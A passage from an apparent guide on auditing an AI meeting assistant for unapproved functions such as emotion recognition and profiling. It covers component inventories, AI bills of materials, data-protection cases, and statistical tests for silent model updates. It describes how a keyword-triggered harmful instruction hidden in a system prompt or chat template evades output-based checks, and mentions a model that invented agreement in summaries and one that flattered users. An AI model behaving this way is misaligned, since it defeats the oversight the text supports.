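In the invented example, the employer had already approved meeting summaries when the HR adviser added a line on each participant's attitude. The adviser could argue that the line was part of the summary, and the approved wording, "transcribe and summarise", is too vague to settle the argument. A search for unapproved functions therefore starts with a more exact list of what the employer approved. The next steps are to describe what each prohibited function would look like and then to inventory the product.

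### The approved-function list

A usable entry states what goes into the function, what comes out, who receives the output and how long anyone keeps it. For the meeting assistant, two invented entries could read:

- Transcribe. Input: meeting audio. Output: the words spoken, with speaker names taken from the participants' logins. Recipients: the participants. Kept for 90 days.
- Summarise. Input: the transcript only. Output: topics, decisions, and tasks with the person who accepted each one. Recipients: the participants. Kept for a year. No statements about anyone's mood, attitude, reliability or performance.

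"The transcript only" means that the summariser may not process the voice recording, which matters for the EU's ban on emotion recognition. The assistant also may not identify people by their voices, because the entry says "taken from the participants' logins". The list also needs a date, the product version, the countries where the function may run and the name of the person who approved it.

The Copilot assessment by Statens It and Økonomistyrelsen is a public example of such a list. Its three approved uses are general internal work such as summarising a report, an internal support chat on subjects like holiday rules, and drafting letters and decisions in citizens' cases. It excludes profiling, fully automated decisions, and any use in which citizens talk to Copilot directly. The agencies issued a second version less than three months after the first, and each authority that uses Copilot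 must add an account of its own processing. The entries describe tasks, so an auditor would still have to translate them into inputs and outputs before comparing them with a database.

### What a prohibited function would leave behind

It helps to write down the expected traces before looking at the product. Otherwise, an auditor who finds "energy: 71" may well accept the first harmless explanation. The traces below are for the meeting assistant. Profiling is included because it needs a legal check.

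| Function | What an auditor would probably see | When it would leave little trace |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion inference from the voice | A label or number for each speaker, perhaps called engagement, tone, empathy or fatigue; audio going to a speech-analytics service | A single model turns audio into a summary, and the mood shows only in the wording |
| Biometric categorisation | A field for accent, origin or ethnicity; stored voice data with group labels | The groups have neutral names such as "cluster 4" |
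| Crime prediction | A risk flag on a person with no link to any event or document | The flag appears in a general list of alerts |
| Profiling | A store with one entry per employee that grows from meeting to meeting | The assistant keeps its notes as free text in its memory |
| Manipulation | An instruction to steer people towards one option; training on approval ratings | The behaviour comes from the model's weights |

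For staff covered by California's new law, the first row should also include scores that the assistant computes from written text.

### The parts of the product

The inventory starts with the models, each with its version and, if the supplier will provide it, a hash. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and in practice it changes whenever the file changes. Adapters, which are small files of extra weights that alter a model's behaviour, also need their own entries, because a supplier can use one to fine-tune a model without changing the base model or its name.

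The inventory should include the full text of system prompts and templates, because a single added sentence can turn a neutral adviser into a pushy one. It should list the tools, which are other programs the model can call, such as a calendar or an HR database. It should also list the data stores, including transcripts, the assistant's memory and any documents it searches before answering. Finally, it should cover software libraries, every flow of data that leaves the product, and settings, including trial features that are switched off and who can switch them on.

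An employer that rents the assistant as an online service can inspect the settings, templates, connected tools and stored outputs, but not the models or most of the libraries, which run on the supplier's computers. Paul and Nandy (2026) explain in *Governance-as-Code* that the AI Act divides the paperwork in a similar way. The provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content, and a company that builds on the model can normally rely on that summary. The company documents the layers it controls, such as its fine-tuning data and the documents the system searches. For each inventory entry it cannot check, the employer should record who supplied the information and when.

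Of the three hypothetical changes to the assistant, the March trial would appear in this inventory as a setting and probably as an extra audio model. The HR adviser's September change would appear as an edited template and a memory that someone had switched on. The June retraining would appear at most as a new model version, and that entry would not show that the assistant had started making up agreement in its summaries.

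### How far a buyer must trace the data

The last item on the inventory can involve a lot of work, as Danish schools found out. In July 2022, Denmark's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, banned the municipality of Helsingør from processing personal data with Google's Chromebooks and its Workspace software for schools. It suspended the ban that September. By late October it had ordered Helsingør and 52 other municipalities to describe the data flows, identify the personal data that went to Google, and establish when Google used the data for its own purposes. The description had to cover the whole technology stack, from the operating system up.

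The deadline was 3 November 2022. The municipalities' association sent material that day but kept finding gaps in it, and delivered the complete set, with 32 annexes, on 30 June 2023. Datatilsynet (2024) accepted the description as adequate but stressed that the municipalities should have produced it before they started using the products.

The mapping also showed that Google was using pupils' data for its own purposes, including developing new features for its operating system and browser. The authority found that Danish school law did not clearly allow the municipalities to hand over data for this, and ordered them to bring the transfers into line with the law.

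A further decision on 29 January 2026 concerned 51 municipalities and the companies that process data for Google. Data went from Google's Irish company to its American parent and on to processors in countries such as India, Mexico and Taiwan, according to Jarbekk and Axelsson in *Privacy Corner*. The municipalities had relied on the chain of contracts and had not assessed whether the data would stay protected in countries whose data protection the EU has not recognised as adequate. Datatilsynet seriously criticised all 51 municipalities and issued two warnings.

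According to Goldschmieding (2026), in *Nyt om persondataret i Danmark*, the authority warned that a municipality would probably break the law if it had not configured the programs as the municipalities' association specified, because those settings blocked the processing that had no legal basis. The authority added that nobody can lawfully buy and start using a product that processes personal data unless they can establish what processing takes place. If a product or its terms change often, the buyer must be able to document after each change that the processing is still lawful, or else stop using the product or find another supplier.

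The case was about school software and data transfers, not emotion recognition. But the obligation comes from the GDPR, so it also applies to an employer that sends 10,000 recorded meetings a month to a supplier. A list of the supplier's subcontractors usually gives names and countries. The employer should also ask what each one does with the audio, since a company described as providing "speech services" could be transcribing or scoring it.

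### AI bills of materials

Some of this information can come in a standard file called an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models, datasets, libraries and services in a product. The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. CycloneDX comes from the OWASP Foundation, a non-profit that works on software security, and has covered machine-learning models since 2023. SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation and has had separate profiles for AI models and datasets since 2024.

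A CycloneDX file lists each component with its name, version, supplier and hashes. For a model, it can also include a model card, which describes the model's task, training data, inputs, outputs and intended uses. Suppose the supplier of the meeting assistant had delivered such a file in March, with the following entry for the trial feature. The entry uses real CycloneDX fields with invented contents.

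| CycloneDX field | Invented entry | What an auditor could learn |
|---|---|---|
| `type` and `name` | machine-learning-model, "speech-insight" | There is a model besides the transcriber and the summariser |
| `task` | audio classification | The model sorts recordings into categories, which transcription does not require |
| `datasets` | acted emotional speech | Someone trained it on examples of emotions |
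| `inputs` and `outputs` | audio; a number from 0 to 100 | It works from the voice and produces a score |
| `useCases` | contact-centre coaching | The supplier designed it for another setting |
| `services`, `data` | employee audio, inbound | Recordings enter a separate service |
| `compositions` | incomplete | The supplier acknowledges gaps in the list |

The training data and the input would be the most revealing. A supplier can give a model any name, and "audio classification" could describe a model that recognizes emotions in speech or one that filters background noise. Training data that includes recordings of actors pretending to be angry would suggest emotion recognition, because a noise filter doesn't need them.

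SPDX records similar information in different fields. One field shows whether a model uses sensitive personal information in training or could use it in operation, with possible values of yes, no and "no assertion". An auditor should treat "no assertion" as a question the supplier has not answered. SPDX can also link a model to its training dataset, and the dataset's entry can name the sensor that collected the data, such as a microphone.

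Both formats make many descriptive fields optional. Software can generate the list of libraries, but someone at the supplier normally has to write the description of a model's purpose, and can leave it out. An auditor can therefore treat a field that indicates emotion recognition as good evidence, but can infer very little from an empty one. The formats also have no obvious place for the change the HR adviser made. CycloneDX can include a prompt as configuration data, but a supplier's file won't contain a prompt template that a customer edited last week.

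### Comparing the evidence

The supplier's own declaration is the easiest evidence to obtain and often the only evidence about what happens on its servers. Its usefulness depends largely on the question asked. A supplier that thinks of engagement as a matter of attention could honestly answer no to "Does the product recognise emotions?" but would find it harder to answer wrongly if asked "Which outputs, other than the words spoken, does the product compute from audio?" Datatilsynet made a related point about public purchasing in the Chromebook case, writing that requirements must go beyond a single line telling the supplier to comply with data protection law.

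Some suppliers and buyers may rely on online compliance checkers, which typically ask questions about a system and report on its status under the AI Act. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman et al., 2026) examined 12 of these tools and tested eight of them on six scenarios, including emotion recognition at work. Many of the 48 resulting reports did not establish whether the user was a provider or a deployer, or exactly which system was being assessed. The study concluded that the checkers are suitable only for early orientation. A more basic problem when looking for unapproved functions is that a checker relies on what the user enters, so it cannot find a mood score that the user doesn't know about.

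Release notes also come from the supplier. They can date a change precisely, but they cover only the changes the supplier considers worth announcing. For example, OpenAI did not proactively announce the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

A dependency scan, which lists the libraries inside the installed software, is more independent. If the assistant's desktop program contained openSMILE, a toolkit that emotion researchers often use to measure pitch, loudness and other features of speech, the employer would have good reason to ask why. The library's presence alone would not prove that the program uses it, since programs often include code they never run. The scan also covers only the employer's own machines, so it will miss the relevant libraries if the supplier computes the score on its own servers.

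Network records show where data goes and how much is sent, even when the content is encrypted. They can expose processing that the customer had overlooked. The Austrian data protection authority found that Microsoft 365 Education had placed tracking cookies on a pupil's device without consent, and Jarbekk and Axelsson report that neither the school nor the education ministry knew. Anyone who inspected the browser could have found the cookies, and Microsoft's documentation described what they did, which included analysing user behaviour. But when the meeting assistant sends audio to its supplier, which passes it on to an emotion-analysis company, the employer's network records show only the first transfer.

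Database schemas, the lists of tables and fields in which a product stores its results, give the most direct evidence of what the product does. If each speaker's name has an "engagement" field next to it and that field contains values, the product is almost certainly scoring people. The schema would not show whether the score comes from the speaker's words or voice. To find that out, the auditor needs either the bill of materials, which lists the model's input, or a record of where the audio went.

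A list of a system's data fields does not show what its free-text fields contain. In February 2026, Italian authorities inspected an Amazon logistics site near Rome where, as Jarbekk and Axelsson describe, managers had recorded workers' diagnoses, strike participation and family troubles on a platform connected to the attendance system. The notes covered more than 1,800 workers. If such a platform keeps everything in one field called "notes", its schema looks harmless, so someone has to read a sample of the entries. Someone also has to read a sample of the meeting assistant's summaries and memory.

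### How complete real inventories are

US federal agencies must publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, examined the inventories of 20 agencies for fiscal year 2022 and found that only five gave comprehensive information on every use they reported. The other 15 had gaps or errors, such as not stating a system's life cycle stage. Two inventories included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI.

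That figure measures how well agencies described the uses they listed, not the share of uses they left out. Omissions are harder to count, but they occur. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March report on the US tax agency, found that the agency's inventory left out some of its AI uses. A May report with the same main title, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that the Small Business Administration had not reported its uses consistently. The Small Business Administration published no inventory for 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Its first, published in March 2026, listed seven uses, which officials said were still in early development.

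EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security's January 2026 inventory contained the information the rules require, but that its entries give little detail about how well the immigration enforcement tools perform. An inventory can therefore meet the reporting requirements and still leave out what a reader wants to know.

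Organizations can easily lose track of systems that belong to someone else. GAO had earlier found that agencies were using facial recognition from partners outside the federal government without knowing exactly who those partners were, according to Biometric Update. Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, checked 50 municipalities in 2025 and found that they had not adequately assessed hundreds of digital school tools before using them.

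An inventory of approved products also leaves out tools that employees use without asking. On 1 December 2026, the Danish authority reported a series of breach notifications from public bodies and companies whose staff had put personal data into public AI services against internal rules. Some employees had used forbidden tools, while others had entered prohibited data into permitted ones. A complete list of tools would not have revealed the breaches involving permitted tools.

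Most of these organisations already had written guidelines and had tried to make staff aware of them. Datatilsynet's *Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI* (2026) concludes that such measures are often not enough by themselves, and suggests technical barriers, logging and spot checks.

*Advarer om ukontrollert KI-bruk i kommunene* (Rognsvåg, 2026) covers municipalities' uncontrolled use of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. It cites an estimate from the Norwegian authority of 30 to 40 incident reports. One of the authority's advisers said the problem was that organisations do not know how AI is being used in their own operations. The true number of incidents is probably much higher, because organisations can only report what they have noticed.

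An employer can estimate how many AI tools its list is missing by compiling a second list in a different way. Suppose, for illustration, that a survey of departments finds 40 tools, network records show 30, and 20 tools appear in both. The survey found 20 of the 30 tools in the network records, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all the tools in use, the total is about 60. The two lists together contain 50 different tools, so about ten are on neither.

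Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of animal populations. It assumes that the two lists miss tools independently, which is optimistic here. If an employee uses a chatbot on a private phone, the company's network records will not show it, and the employee may not mention it in a survey. The real number of missing tools is therefore probably above ten.

### Keeping the inventory current

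An accurate inventory can be out of date within a week. Paul and Nandy tested a partial remedy, a set of 43 automatic checks that compare a running system with its declared requirements. One of their two test systems was a chatbot that gave advice in a regulated field, answering 12,000 queries a day using a collection of 84,000 documents. The checks compared the collection's current hash with the one stored at the time of assessment.

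The comparison detected the first rebuild of the collection. The model's weights had not changed, and the team never updated its written record, a standard form called a FactSheet. Three rebuilds over six weeks raised the number of fabricated answers on a fixed set of 500 questions from 16 (3.2%) to about 36 (7.1%). The team had also edited the chatbot's prompt template three times in eight weeks. Its version-control system had recorded every edit, but none had triggered a review.

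The evidence is slight. Paul and Nandy built the checks and ran the evaluation themselves, on only two systems. The checks found every problem that manual auditing had found, eight in the chatbot and four in the other system. For the chatbot, they took 18 hours of work, compared with 72 for the audit. But comparing the checks with an audit can't reveal problems that both missed, and Paul and Nandy report no false-alarm rate. They also describe the rebuilds as weekly but count only three in six weeks.

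The basic idea is still sound, because comparing hashes takes little computation and doesn't depend on anyone remembering to fill in a form. The meeting assistant's employer could have stored hashes of the summary template and the exported settings and compared them every night. It would then have learned of the HR adviser's edit the next morning. But a changed hash shows only that something is different, so a corrected typo triggers the same alert as a new instruction to assess people. The employer also cannot hash a model that runs on the supplier's servers, so it would have to use statistical tests to look for changes in the model's answers.

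### Abilities without a component

An inventory lists components, so it can miss an ability that a general model has without a separate component. A model that summarises meetings today could describe each speaker's mood tomorrow with the same weights, the same hash and the same entry in the bill of materials. An entry that gives the task as "text generation" would be accurate for both uses. An auditor who finds no emotion module has therefore ruled out a separate module, but the system may still be able to infer emotions.

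The inventory can still rule out some functions if it shows how the parts connect. Suppose one model in the meeting assistant turns speech into text, and a second model receives only that text and writes the summary. The second model then cannot use the tone of anyone's voice, whatever its capabilities. This holds only if the transcript contains nothing but the words spoken, because notes from the first model such as "sighs" or "raised voice" would give the second model some information about how people sounded.

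Suppliers can also build the assistant around a single model that takes in audio and writes the summary directly. The inventory would then list audio as the input and text as the output, as the employer approved, but it would not show whether the model uses the speakers' tone. Someone would have to test the assistant's behavior to find out.

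## Noticing that the model or product has changed

The employer can keep relying on its inventory only if it notices later changes to the product, and it often can't count on its supplier to report them.

### Why nobody may tell the deployer

The supplier of the meeting assistant may rent its language model from another company, so news of a change must pass through both companies to reach the employer. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that model providers update weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure while their customers keep using the same address. With an ordinary software library, the customer normally decides when to install a new version.

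Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, scored the public documentation of nine model providers. All nine offered versioned or dated model names, but only two published a list of which dated version each general name currently stood for. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten releases. Eight of the nine published a changelog. Launches and prices usually appeared there, but fewer than half of the providers documented changes in how an existing model behaved, and only two flagged changes relevant to safety. An outsider could not verify at any of the nine that the model answering a request was the one in the published safety tests. (One person did the scoring and a second checked the evidence.)

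Sometimes the provider doesn't know about a change either. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded its Claude models' answers for weeks in 2025 before anyone detected the bugs. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to one model.

The employer can ask its supplier to request a fixed, dated version of the model, which is called pinning. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends pinning where possible and rerunning tests after every update, even a minor one. Pinning helps, but the version name in a response is only the provider's own statement. The employer should also check that its contract allows testing, because Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers had terms that forbid benchmarking or could discourage it.

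### Changes that should trigger a review

Seven kinds of change can give the meeting assistant a function that nobody approved:

| Change | What could come with it | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | New habits in an old feature, such as invented agreement | Dated version name; answers to fixed prompts |
| System prompt or template | An instruction to assess people or to push one option | The text or its hash |
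| Adapter | Fine-tuned behaviour under the same base-model name | The adapter's hash, if the supplier provides it; answers to fixed prompts |
| Tool | Access to HR records, or the power to act on them | Connected programs and their permissions |
| Input type | Voice or video, which can bring the EU's emotion ban into play | Settings and data flows |
| Memory | Profiles that grow from meeting to meeting | The setting, the storage period and the entries |
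| Default setting | A trial feature that switches itself on for everyone | Exported settings |

Existing rules often require a new assessment after a "material change" or "substantial modification" without saying how much behaviour has to change. Abraham and Bucknall propose a graded system for providers. Providers would have to carry out a full re-evaluation after a large shift in abilities or refusals, update the documentation after a measurable drift in answers, and disclose a change to a component, such as the system prompt or a tool, within a fixed period. The proposal's numerical thresholds are illustrative.

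An employer could apply the same idea with its approved-function list. It would briefly check any change in the table against the list, and conduct a full review if a function's inputs, outputs, recipients or storage period changed.

### Comparing files

Anyone who holds a system's files can check for changes by comparing the files' hashes with stored ones. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this method by recording the hashes of six components of an AI agent, then altering one component at a time, for example by swapping the model or adding an instruction to the system prompt. The comparison detected every alteration.

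In the test, the hash comparison missed two changes to parts that were not on its list. Raising the temperature, a setting for how randomly the model picks its words, altered 33.3% of the outputs. Adding an instruction to the chat template, the format that wraps each message, altered 77.5%. The comparison did flag a harmless rewording of the system prompt, which was on the list. A hash comparison detects changes only to the parts on its list, so the list should include the temperature and the chat template as well as the more obvious parts.

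Online services rarely give customers hashes. Of the providers and hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only the host Replicate identified each deployed version by a hash of its contents.

### Comparing answers

An employer who has access only to the product's interface can send the same prompts on a schedule and compare the answers with stored ones. For a meeting assistant, the prompts would be recordings, ideally of staged meetings, that the employer runs through the product every week.

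A language model that judges new answers without comparing them to the stored ones can miss changes to an agent. When Su and colleagues tested this approach on their altered agents, GPT-5-nano accepted 94.1% of the outputs and a simple rule-based check accepted 88.6%, because most of the altered agents still gave correct answers. When the researchers told GPT-5-nano to look for signs of tampering, it flagged 54.0% of the outputs from the unaltered agent and 52.6% of those from the agent with an altered prompt.

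Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) is the best-known early demonstration of comparing a model's behavior over time. They asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four.

Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less able. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a change in behaviour does not establish a change in ability. They found that GPT-4 responded differently to certain prompts, but found no evidence that it had lost ability. The details of the test, which asked whether numbers were prime, support them. The June version called nearly all the numbers composite, and half were prime, so it was bound to score about 50% however well it might have done with a different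 prompt.

A change in behaviour is reason enough to investigate a system for unapproved functions, even if the older model was capable of the same behaviour. For example, the assistant might start to comment on people's moods.

A basic measure is the share of test requests whose outcome differs between versions. *RADE* (2026) uses it for outcomes such as answering, refusing or passing a request to a person. The measure identifies the requests that someone should inspect, but it misses changes in content that leave the type of outcome the same. For example, a summary with a new remark about someone's attitude would still count as a summary.

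### Model equality testing

Language models vary their wording, so two different summaries of one recording prove nothing by themselves. The question is whether the answers differ more between the two dates than they do within each date. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test:

1. Choose about 25 prompts and collect an average of ten answers to each from a reference, which can be the same service at an earlier date. Collect as many from the current service with the same settings.
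2. Compare answers to the same prompt in pairs and count the positions at which both have the same token (a word or part of a word). "The team agreed to" and "The team decided to" match at three positions out of four.
3. Average the counts for pairs within the reference sample (A), for pairs within the new sample (B), and for pairs with one answer from each (C).
4. Calculate A + B − 2C. This is a simplified form of a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy.
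5. Shuffle all the answers into two random groups and recalculate, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value as large as the real one, conclude that the service has changed.

If nothing has changed, the three averages are about equal and the statistic is close to zero. Suppose two answers match at 12 positions on average when both come from the reference sample, at 13 when both come from the new sample, and at 10 when one comes from each. The statistic is then 12 + 13 − 2 × 10 = 5, and the shuffles show whether a 5 could easily arise by chance.

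Gao and colleagues mostly drew extra reference samples instead of shuffling, since shuffling can somewhat reduce statistical power. A customer can't draw more reference samples once the old version is gone.

The power of a test is the share of real changes that it detects. In simulations with 250 answers per sample and a 5% false-alarm level, the test's median power was 77.4% against watermarking (hidden statistical marks in the text) and quantization (storing a model's weights less precisely to save money). It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Someone searching for side effects therefore doesn't need to guess what the supplier trained on.

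The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints, each a particular model served by a particular company, in the summer of 2024. All of them offered one of four Llama models, whose weights Meta had published, so there was a trustworthy reference to compare against. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from the reference, some by about as much as a different model's would have. Each audit cost less than $1.

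### Cheaper and more sensitive tests

A test that costs $1 is too expensive to run every hour on many services. Newer methods get more information from each request.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) detect model changes by sending the letter "x" and requesting one token in reply, along with the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the method compares averages over repeated requests. Almost any retraining shifts these averages. But only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through the marketplace OpenRouter returned probabilities.

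The 2026 method from Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues works without token probabilities. At the lowest temperature, a model nearly always picks its top token, so most prompts give the same reply every time. A few prompts leave two tokens nearly tied for most likely, and the reply varies between them. Even a tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and the reply stops varying. The researchers searched for such prompts by trial and error on 131 endpoints and found none on about a fifth of them.

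In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they choose most often, so the test compares how often each option comes up.

The table reports AUC for three of the methods. AUC is the chance that a method rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

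| Method | Reported detection | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing, in the 2025 comparison | AUC 0.67 on mostly small changes | $146 a year, hourly sampling |
| Log probability tracking | AUC 0.915 on the same changes | $0.14 a year, hourly sampling |
| Near-tied prompts | AUC 0.90; model equality testing reached 0.61 in the same study | $2.20 a year, hourly checks |
| Multiple-choice favourites | More than 99.5% correct decisions for four models, when the change was a complete swap | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit of 250 requests |

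The last row's figure isn't comparable with the others because it is for an easier task. When a tester can run an authentic copy of the model locally, the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) detects more than earlier tests did with the same small number of requests.

Adapters are harder to detect than full fine-tuning. In one small model in the 2025 study, 256 steps of adapter training moved the weights about 250 times less than 256 steps of full fine-tuning. A supplier that customises a rented model with an adapter may therefore change the model's behaviour without setting off an alarm.

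Both of Chauvin's teams also monitored real services. The 2025 team monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When the team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one added that it makes changes regularly. The 2026 team monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. A public changelog confirmed that one of these was the host redirecting requests to an entirely different model.

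Most of these tests need an interface that accepts any text, but a meeting assistant takes only meetings as input. Its supplier can send the letter "x" to the underlying model every hour, but the employer can't. If the product allows uploads, the employer can instead run 25 staged recordings through it ten times each and apply model equality testing to the 250 summaries.

### How many summaries a rare change requires

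A general test may miss a change that affects few answers. If the employer knows which behaviour it is worried about, it can count instances of that behaviour directly.

Suppose, for illustration, that the old version of the assistant remarks on a speaker's mood in 1% of summaries and the new version does so in 3%. The employer wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The standard formula for comparing two shares gives the number of summaries it needs from each version:

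n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.97) ÷ (0.03 − 0.01)² ≈ 770

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much the two counts vary by chance. With 770 summaries per version, the employer would expect about eight mood remarks from the old version and 23 from the new one. With 100 per version, it would expect about one and three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Using 770 different recordings is better than summarising ten recordings 77 times each, because a model may comment only on heated arguments, and ten recordings may not include one.

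Frequent testing also produces false alarms. An employer that ran this test every day at the 5% level would expect 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 of them in 30 days, even if nothing changed. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 79%. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the level for each day's test to about 0.17% and doubles the required sample to about 1,550 summaries per version. Even without the correction, 770 new summaries a day would come to 23,100 a month, more than twice the number of meetings the employer records. It makes sense to run a less demanding general test often and the large count only after an alarm or a known update.

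*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) offers another solution, a test that works like a series of bets that the behaviour has changed. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1, multiplies it by a factor based on each batch of answers, and raises an alarm if it reaches 20. If nothing has changed, the stake isn't expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore check after every batch and stop at any time without pushing the overall false-alarm rate above that limit.

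Researchers tried the test on models whose safety training they had removed by fine-tuning, and looked for changes in toxic language. It detected almost 80% of even the least altered versions of one model within 2,000 answers, and often needed only hundreds. Testers can also set a tolerance to ignore shifts too small to matter. But the test needs an answer to each prompt from both versions, so the employer has to store plenty of the old version's answers before an update arrives.

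### Changes that the prompts do not touch

If a change leaves the answers to the test prompts unchanged, more testing with those prompts won't reveal it. Su and colleagues proved that a change can raise the probability of an alarm by at most N × ε in any test that uses N answers. Here ε is the average difference between the two versions' answers to the test prompts, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. If the change affects one answer in 10,000, the probability of an alarm in a test with 250 answers is at most 2.5 percentage points above the false-alarm rate.

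They also built such a case by adding to a system prompt a harmful instruction that took effect only when a certain word appeared. On the ordinary test set, every decision matched the unaltered agent's. On 58 prompts containing the word, 81.0% of the outputs were harmful. The hash comparison caught this change because the system prompt was on the list of components it checked. When the researchers hid a similar instruction in the chat template, which was not on the list, both methods missed it.

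This could happen at the employer without anyone intending harm. A test account with the default template and no memory would never run the line that the HR adviser added in September. Comparing only the summaries would miss the March trial's engagement score, which is in a separate field. The employer should therefore run its tests with the templates and memory settings that its teams use, and compare every output field. The test recordings should include raised voices, long silences and disagreements. *RADE* also recommends using a fresh set of prompts alongside the fixed one, which gives some chance of detecting changes that the fixed set misses.

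When a service passes a model equality test, the result applies only to the prompts tested. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used this method to check unofficial resellers of AI models, warns against treating a pass as proof that the service is genuine.

### Harmless changes

More sensitive tests also detect more trivial changes. When *AgentProv* (2026) added a system message containing only a single space to five open models and changed nothing else, model equality testing reported a change in three of them. The same study found that 44% of 75 commercial endpoints departed from the model's official chat template, so such differences are common. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that providers also choose temperatures, default system prompts and software, usually without documenting their choices.

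Some tests are designed to ignore such differences. The one in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged 78% of swapped models and only 8% of small temperature changes, but it also flagged 61% of cases in which the same model reasoned for longer or shorter. A test that detects only swapped models is also less useful for this search, because it would miss a new system prompt, one of the changes the employer most needs to know about.

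Nobody has measured what share of real alarms involves a prohibited function, but it is probably very small, because companies constantly change models to save money or fix faults. The employer learns from an alarm when to test, but not what the product has gained. A supplier with the weights can narrow this down by comparing the internals of the two versions. The employer can ask the supplier what changed, postpone the update if the contract allows it, and read the summaries that differ most from the stored ones. In June, the employer would have found summaries that listed colleagues as accepting tasks in a staged meeting, although they said nothing in the script.

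## Testing for emotion recognition and profiling

An employer that cannot look inside the meeting assistant can still choose its inputs and examine its outputs, which auditors call a behavioural audit. The main tool of such an audit for emotion recognition and profiling is the paired-input test. The auditor gives the product two inputs that differ in one feature, such as the speaker's tone of voice, and checks whether the outputs differ.

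### Three questions that need different tests

Someone who asks whether the assistant recognises emotions may be asking any of three questions, and a test that answers one may not answer the others.

| Question | Test | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Can the system infer the trait when asked? | Ask it directly, in several ways | Whether the product ever uses this ability |
| Does it infer the trait unasked? | Give it ordinary work and search every output for labels, scores and remarks | Whether the inference came from the voice or the words |
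| Does the inference affect what it outputs? | Compare paired inputs | Whether the system identified an emotion or reacted to something simpler, such as loudness |

A speaker's tone can change a model's behaviour even when the model rarely labels that tone correctly. Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, used a speech synthesiser to read out 353 tasks in four versions, combining neutral or frustrated wording with a neutral or frustrated voice. They played the recordings to eight models that take in audio directly. When only the voice was frustrated, no model labelled it "frustrated" in more than 3.1% of recordings, and for seven models the voice had no detectable effect on how many tasks they solved. The eighth, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, solved 7.7 percentage points more tasks when the voice was frustrated, even though it labelled only 1.7% of those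 recordings as frustrated. An auditor who only asked that model about the speaker's tone would have missed the effect.

An emotion label that the system produces without being asked is the most serious finding under the EU's ban on emotion inference at work, because it shows that the system does infer emotions, not only that it can. If emotional cues in the input only change the system's outputs, more tests are usually needed.

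### The procedure

1. **Choose the person and the trait.** An employee's anger and a customer's anger need separate tests, because the EU ban protects only the employee. Write down in advance which differences in the outputs will count.
2. **Build the pairs.** For anger, one person records the same script calmly and angrily, with the same microphone in the same room. For profiling, the same person can read two scripts that differ in one remark, such as "I'm picking up my grandson" and "I'm picking up my flatmate".
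3. **Check the pairs without the product.** Listeners who don't know which recording is which should be able to hear the difference, and someone should confirm that the words match. When Luo's team had a language model rewrite 400 tasks in a frustrated style, 47 of the rewrites failed a check for missing information, and the team dropped them.
4. **Build control pairs.** These are two separate recordings of the same script in the same tone.
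5. **Run everything through the whole product.** Use the settings and templates that real teams use, and run the recordings in random order. Each recording needs a fresh account, because the assistant's memory of the calm version could otherwise influence its summary of the angry one. A test for profiling needs one account and several meetings instead, since profiles build up over time.
6. **Collect every output and compare the pairs.** The people who judge whether two outputs differ should not know which pairs are controls.

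Testing the underlying model instead of the product can overstate or understate what the product can do. The model may be able to detect anger in a voice, but the product can't use that ability if it gives the model only a transcript. Or the product may add an instruction that brings out an ability the model rarely shows by default.

Instructing a model to attend to how a person speaks can greatly affect how often it flags frustration. In *Does the Voice Matter?*, Michael, Ellis and colleagues (2026) used recordings of patients talking to an automated clinical phone agent, including 39 one-word replies that human annotators had labelled as frustrated. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 23 of these replies when the prompt told it to attend to how the patient spoke, but only four with a general prompt that the researchers also used for transcripts.

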